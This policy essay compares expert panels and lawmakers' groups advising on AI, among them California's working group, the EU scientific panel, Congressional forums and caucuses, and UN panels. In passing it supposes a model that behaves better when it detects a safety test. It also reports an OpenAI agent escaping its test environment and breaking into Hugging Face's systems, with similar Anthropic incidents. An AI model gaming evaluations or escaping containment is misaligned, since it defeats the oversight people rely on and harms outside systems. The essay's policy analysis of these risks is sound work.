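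A rebuilt office could therefore end each AI study with a list of the questions nobody could answer, and set aside part of its budget to pay outside teams to work on them. Five percent of a $45 million budget would be about $2.3 million a year, enough for a few small testing projects. The 1972 law already lets OTA contract with universities, companies and individuals, so Congress might not need to pass a new law.

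## Case histories of expert panels and lawmakers' groups on AI

The Office of Technology Assessment formed a panel of outside experts for each study, but a government can also convene such experts without a science office. Since 2023 the European Commission, the United Nations, California's governor and members of the US Congress have all done so for AI. These cases are about AI, so they apply more directly than evidence on child welfare or veterans' bills. But the oldest began only three years ago, and nobody knows what the laws would have looked like without the experts.

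### Choices in designing a panel

The most obvious choice is who appoints the members. A governor who wants light regulation can appoint eminent people who have already argued for it, and then has no need to interfere with their work. An open call with published criteria makes this harder to do unnoticed.

A panel that reports to an agency will mostly study what that agency has to decide, which may be of little use to a lawmaker whose job is to question the agency.

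Some panels can only answer questions, while others can also raise issues themselves. The second kind has a clear advantage for AI, because lawmakers can't ask about a danger they have never heard of. If researchers discovered that a model behaves better whenever it detects a safety test, for example, a panel of this kind wouldn't have to wait for a question before warning a committee whose bill relies on such tests.

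A panel needs access to confidential information to check what companies claim, but members who sign secrecy agreements to get it may be unable to tell lawmakers what they found.

Lastly, a government may have a duty to reply to a panel's advice. By convention, the UK government responds to a select committee's report within two months. It can reject the advice, but it has to give reasons, which the committee can then challenge. Where no such duty exists, a government can ignore a panel without explaining why.

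### California's working group

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener on frontier models, the most capable AI systems. It mainly covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, pay for yearly outside audits and report safety incidents, and the state could have sued them over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

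The same day, Newsom announced that three experts would help the state design better rules: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who runs the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published a draft in March 2025, took comments and finished its report in June.

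Legislators had no formal say in who joined the group or what it studied. The state Assembly's privacy committee held its own hearing in May, between the group's draft and final reports. The hearing's background paper, *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025), discussed frontier models alongside simpler software that helps decide who gets a job, a flat or bail. It described the harm from such software as concrete and common, and the risks of frontier models as "speculative and remote" for the moment, though possibly catastrophic. The governor's group studied only frontier models, so whoever convenes a panel can decide which of the legislature's problems get expert attention.

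The group's report argued that AI developers should have to disclose more, citing the history of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which had kept evidence of harm to themselves. Wiener had already introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, and expanded it in July to include parts of the report. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| What the working group recommended | What SB 53 requires |
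|---|---|
| Public information about safety practices and testing | Large developers publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Protection for employees whose job is to assess or manage the gravest risks |
| A system for reporting harmful incidents | Developers report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk |
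| Independent testing, with legal protection for outside researchers | Large developers describe how far they used outside evaluators; researchers get no new protection |
| Thresholds that reflect several factors and that the state can update | 10²⁶ operations, plus $500 million in yearly revenue for the heaviest duties; a state department recommends updates each year |
| Information about how developers obtain training data | Nothing |

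Most of the report's main ideas on disclosure and testing entered the law at least in part, a better record than most advisory reports have. But the group deserves only some of the credit, because SB 1047 had already included published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. The group mainly helped separate the parts of that bill the governor would sign from the parts he wouldn't. It is awkward for a governor to veto a bill that follows his own panel's advice. Wiener probably used the report both instrumentally, to shape the new bill, and tactically, to make it harder to veto.

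Critics had reason to distrust the choice of members, because Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 and founded an AI company, World Labs. Under the biased-expert model, though, her support for mandatory disclosure was more persuasive than the same advice from someone who had backed the stricter bill.

Legislators cut back the recommendation on independent testing the most. A version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before the final vote. The working group had taken no position on any particular bill, so it had no role in explaining what the state would lose. It also had no continuing duties. If legislators want to know in 2027 whether the computing threshold still makes sense, they will have recommendations from the Department of Technology under the law, but they will have to find the researchers themselves.

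### The EU's scientific panel

The EU designed its panel to last. The AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to help the AI Office enforce the rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the European Commission appoints up to 60 experts for renewable two-year terms. It must include between one and three nationals of each EU country, and of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, if suitable people apply. Nationals of these 30 countries must fill at least four-fifths of the seats.

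Zenner (2025) writes in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that member states had pressed for these quotas. Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament, doubted that every small country had an expert on the most advanced AI. Zenner also thought that earlier EU expert groups had been full of generalists, and that this one needed people who had tested frontier models independently of the companies that develop them.

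The results look better than Zenner feared. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* lists 60 members, with at least one from each of the 27 EU countries and 49 from the EU, Norway or Iceland. They include well-known specialists such as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the testing organisation Apollo Research. The quotas may have kept out stronger candidates, but the Commission still found people whose job is testing models.

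Members can't be employed by an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare their interests publicly, unlike the UK Parliament's seconded researchers.

The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning about a particular model. Members can start preparing one at any time, without a request. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), they need reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that it meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", which bring extra duties for its developer. At least 31 of the 60 members have to agree. Once the AI Office has all the information it wants, it has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, such as demanding documents or evaluating the model, or to close the alert.

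Few advisers have a right like this, but the regulation weakens it in several ways. A member who leads a task can ask for a company's confidential documents if 20 members agree, but the AI Office can refuse. If it approves, only that member and the other people assigned to the task, normally two, may read them. The other 57 might then have to vote on an alert without seeing the best evidence for it. The Commission pays members for tasks that the AI Office requests, so those who prepare an alert on their own initiative seem to go unpaid. The AI Office has to explain why it refused a request for documents, but the regulation doesn't require it to explain why it closed an alert.

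By late November 2026, the Commission had announced no qualified alert, but the panel had done some useful work. In July an OpenAI agent had escaped from its testing environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later disclosed similar incidents. The panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to say how often models had escaped, whether this had affected the EU and what they had changed since. On 23 November the members met in person for the first time and discussed the scope of their initial work, including evaluations, cyber risk and biological weapons.

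The panel's connection to lawmakers is indirect. The European Parliament helped to write the Act that created it, but the regulation gives the Parliament no part in choosing the panel's members and no right to question them. The panel advises the AI Office and national enforcement authorities. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the panel's chair and vice-chair also met the AI Board, which represents member states, and an advisory forum of companies and civil society groups. The same newsletter reports that two members of the European Parliament joined an open letter urging EU leaders to enforce the rules fully and check companies' claims. If the Parliament had a direct channel to the panel, these members could have raised their concerns with it.

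Farrell (2026) notes in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* that the post of lead scientific adviser to the Commission's AI Office sits several levels below the political decision-makers and was still empty in April, well over a year after applications opened.

The panel is more promising as a channel from lawmakers to researchers. One of its legal tasks is to help develop methods for evaluating models, so researchers who know what the law requires will be working on the missing tools. The panel is new, so it is not yet clear whether this works.

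### Forums, caucuses and committees in Congress

In Congress, lawmakers have led the main efforts themselves. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine AI Insight Forums with Senators Heinrich, Rounds and Young between September and December 2023. More than 150 guests took part in all. The first forum drew more than 60 senators, far more than a hearing does.

About half of the 22 guests at that first forum, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, ran or had run technology companies. Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher who criticised proposals for AI licences, was one of the few guests who studied AI systems for a living. The public and press couldn't attend, and senators had to submit their questions in writing. Privacy can encourage people to be frank, but here it also prevented other experts from correcting what the executives said.

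Schumer told reporters that every guest had raised a hand when asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI. The question was too vague to reveal their disagreements about licences, open models and liability.

The four senators published a roadmap in May 2024. It called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-military AI research and development, and left most of the rules to committees. Funding was easier to support because companies and universities both gain from it. The forums may have taught senators a good deal, but Congress still had no general law on AI safety in November 2026, and the guests had no further role once the forums ended.

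A smaller event in April 2026 had the same weakness. A House Oversight subcommittee invited executives, academics and others to a roundtable. AP reported that members' worries ranged from fake pornography to human extinction, and that one member feared an AI system might refuse a lethal military order on moral grounds. Researchers could study that by giving models simulated orders and counting the refusals, but with a single roundtable, nobody is responsible for turning the worry into a research question and reporting back.

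Three representatives launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on 19 November 2026, and it is meant to be ongoing. A caucus has no formal power over bills and usually no budget of its own. In its launch statement, Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026), the caucus promises to develop and endorse bills, connect offices with outside experts, and help members who don't sit on the relevant committees to contribute. It will also bring in developers, technical experts and officials to brief members and staff when a serious AI incident happens.

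Such briefings could fill a gap, because an aide who hears that a model has escaped its test environment now has to guess whom to call. But under the statement, researchers have no seat, no term and no way to raise a matter themselves, and they attend when members invite them. Invitations will also depend on whom members know. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe the caucus as drawing on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community, a list that leaves out universities and independent testers.

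Seven of the AI safety caucus's 26 founding members are Republicans. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, considers this notable because the White House opposes regulating AI. Including the three co-chairs, eight of the 29 members are Republicans, a much more balanced party mix than recent bills to revive the Office of Technology Assessment have attracted.

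The caucus is in one respect less neutral than the veterans caucus in Zelizer's experiments. It plans to endorse bills and publish opinion articles, so members who dislike its aims may treat its experts as advocates. It could reduce this problem by keeping its incident briefings open to every office and separate from its campaigns. The caucus has to register again when the new Congress meets in January.

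A dedicated committee could give researchers a more stable channel to lawmakers. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, had not ruled out a select committee on AI, but that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both chambers but lost the Democratic leadership election to Schumer, who hasn't taken a public position on the proposal.

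Those committee leaders have a point, because a select committee usually can't send bills to the floor, so researchers might spend two years advising a body that doesn't write the law. A select committee would still have advantages over a caucus, since Congress could give it money, permanent staff and the power to subpoena companies' test results. These resources wouldn't guarantee researchers a role, so the committee's founding resolution would need to create one, for instance a technical panel that both parties choose and that can add items to the agenda.

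| Body | Who chooses the experts | Can experts raise matters unasked? | Access to companies' secrets | Duty to reply to experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California working group | The governor | Within its one report | None | None |
| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | Yes | If the AI Office agrees, for the few members on a task | The AI Office must act on an alert or close it |
| Senate Insight Forums | Four senators | At a single session | None | None |
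| House AI caucus | Members, event by event | No stated procedure | None | None |
| Select or joint committee | The committee | Only if Congress or the committee allows it | By subpoena, if Congress grants the power | None, unless Congress creates one |

Company influence is hardest to limit in the bodies that lawmakers run, because these bodies have no rule on who may attend. Some leaders don't see this as a problem. Mike Johnson, the outgoing Speaker, said that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write AI rules than the people building the technology, and wanted a partnership with the companies, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. Johnson is right that company researchers often know more about their own models, but they can share this knowledge as witnesses without helping to decide the rules.

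### Panels that answer to many governments

International panels have to satisfy governments that disagree about AI. The International AI Safety Report, which the UK commissioned from Bengio after a summit in 2023, separates scientific and political roles. Bengio and a large team of experts write the text, and an advisory panel with nominees from 30 countries, the EU, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the UN comments on it. Under the procedures published with the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), contributors should seek consensus, but the report may record dissenting views.

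That rule is valuable because consensus can easily mislead lawmakers. If half of the experts think a risk is serious and half think it is negligible, they might all accept a sentence like "more research is needed". A legislator would learn more from the two opposing views and the evidence that would decide between them. The EU panel could have this problem too, since its rules may include a "silence procedure", in which members who don't object by a deadline count as agreeing. The panel should also publish its vote counts, because an alert that passed by 31 votes to 29 would mean something quite different from a unanimous one.

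The UN's scientific panel on AI has stronger political backing but looser limits on industry involvement. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members, who come from many regions and fields, in February 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel On AI Begins Work On Global Impact Study*. While states were negotiating the design, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested a main committee of experts with no direct ties to companies or governments. Each working group below it could have included up to three people with industry ties. The panel that the UN created includes a Google DeepMind executive.

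Morse and colleagues also proposed a council of 40 states that could change the wording of the annual report if two-thirds agreed to each amendment. Governments that have approved a text find it harder to dismiss later, but they might weaken findings they dislike. Under this rule, 27 states could rewrite a scientific conclusion, although 14 could block them. Letting states add dissenting footnotes, which Morse and colleagues also recommend, seems safer, because readers can then see what the scientists wrote and who objected.

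The UN panel's members have already disagreed in public about how to discuss AI risk. At an event in September, DeepMind executive Joelle Barral warned against "investing in fear", while Bengio wanted scientists to separate what they know from what they can plausibly extrapolate (The Straits Times, *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*). The two positions are compatible, but they would probably lead to different summaries of the same evidence.

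Bengio, one of the most respected people in the field, chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel. If all three panels issue the same warning, lawmakers shouldn't count it as three independent opinions. Bodies that appoint experts could check for this overlap and reserve some seats for people who serve on no other panel.

### Advice at the speed of AI

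Setting up a panel can take longer than writing its first report. The Commission opened its call for experts in June 2025 and appointed them in June 2026. The panel already existed when the Hugging Face incident happened, but the special meeting on loss of control took place at least ten weeks later. California's group was faster, taking less than nine months from the veto to the final report, partly because the governor simply chose its leaders. The UN panel's first report was due about five months after the panel was appointed. At its first meeting, Secretary-General António Guterres said the members were in "a race against time", according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*.

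A slow report can still be useful if its subject changes slowly. California's advice on whistleblowers and incident reports didn't depend on what the newest model could do, so it was still sound when the legislature voted. Advice on a computing threshold goes out of date much sooner. A panel with limited time should probably write long reports on questions that change slowly, and short notes that it revises often on questions that change quickly.

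Even an eminent advisory panel is too slow for some questions if its members have other jobs. Farrell reports that when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, in April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published its own test results within six days. The institute has full-time staff and had access to the model, and it can pay technical experts twice a normal civil service salary. But it works for the government, so members of Parliament can't tell it what to test.
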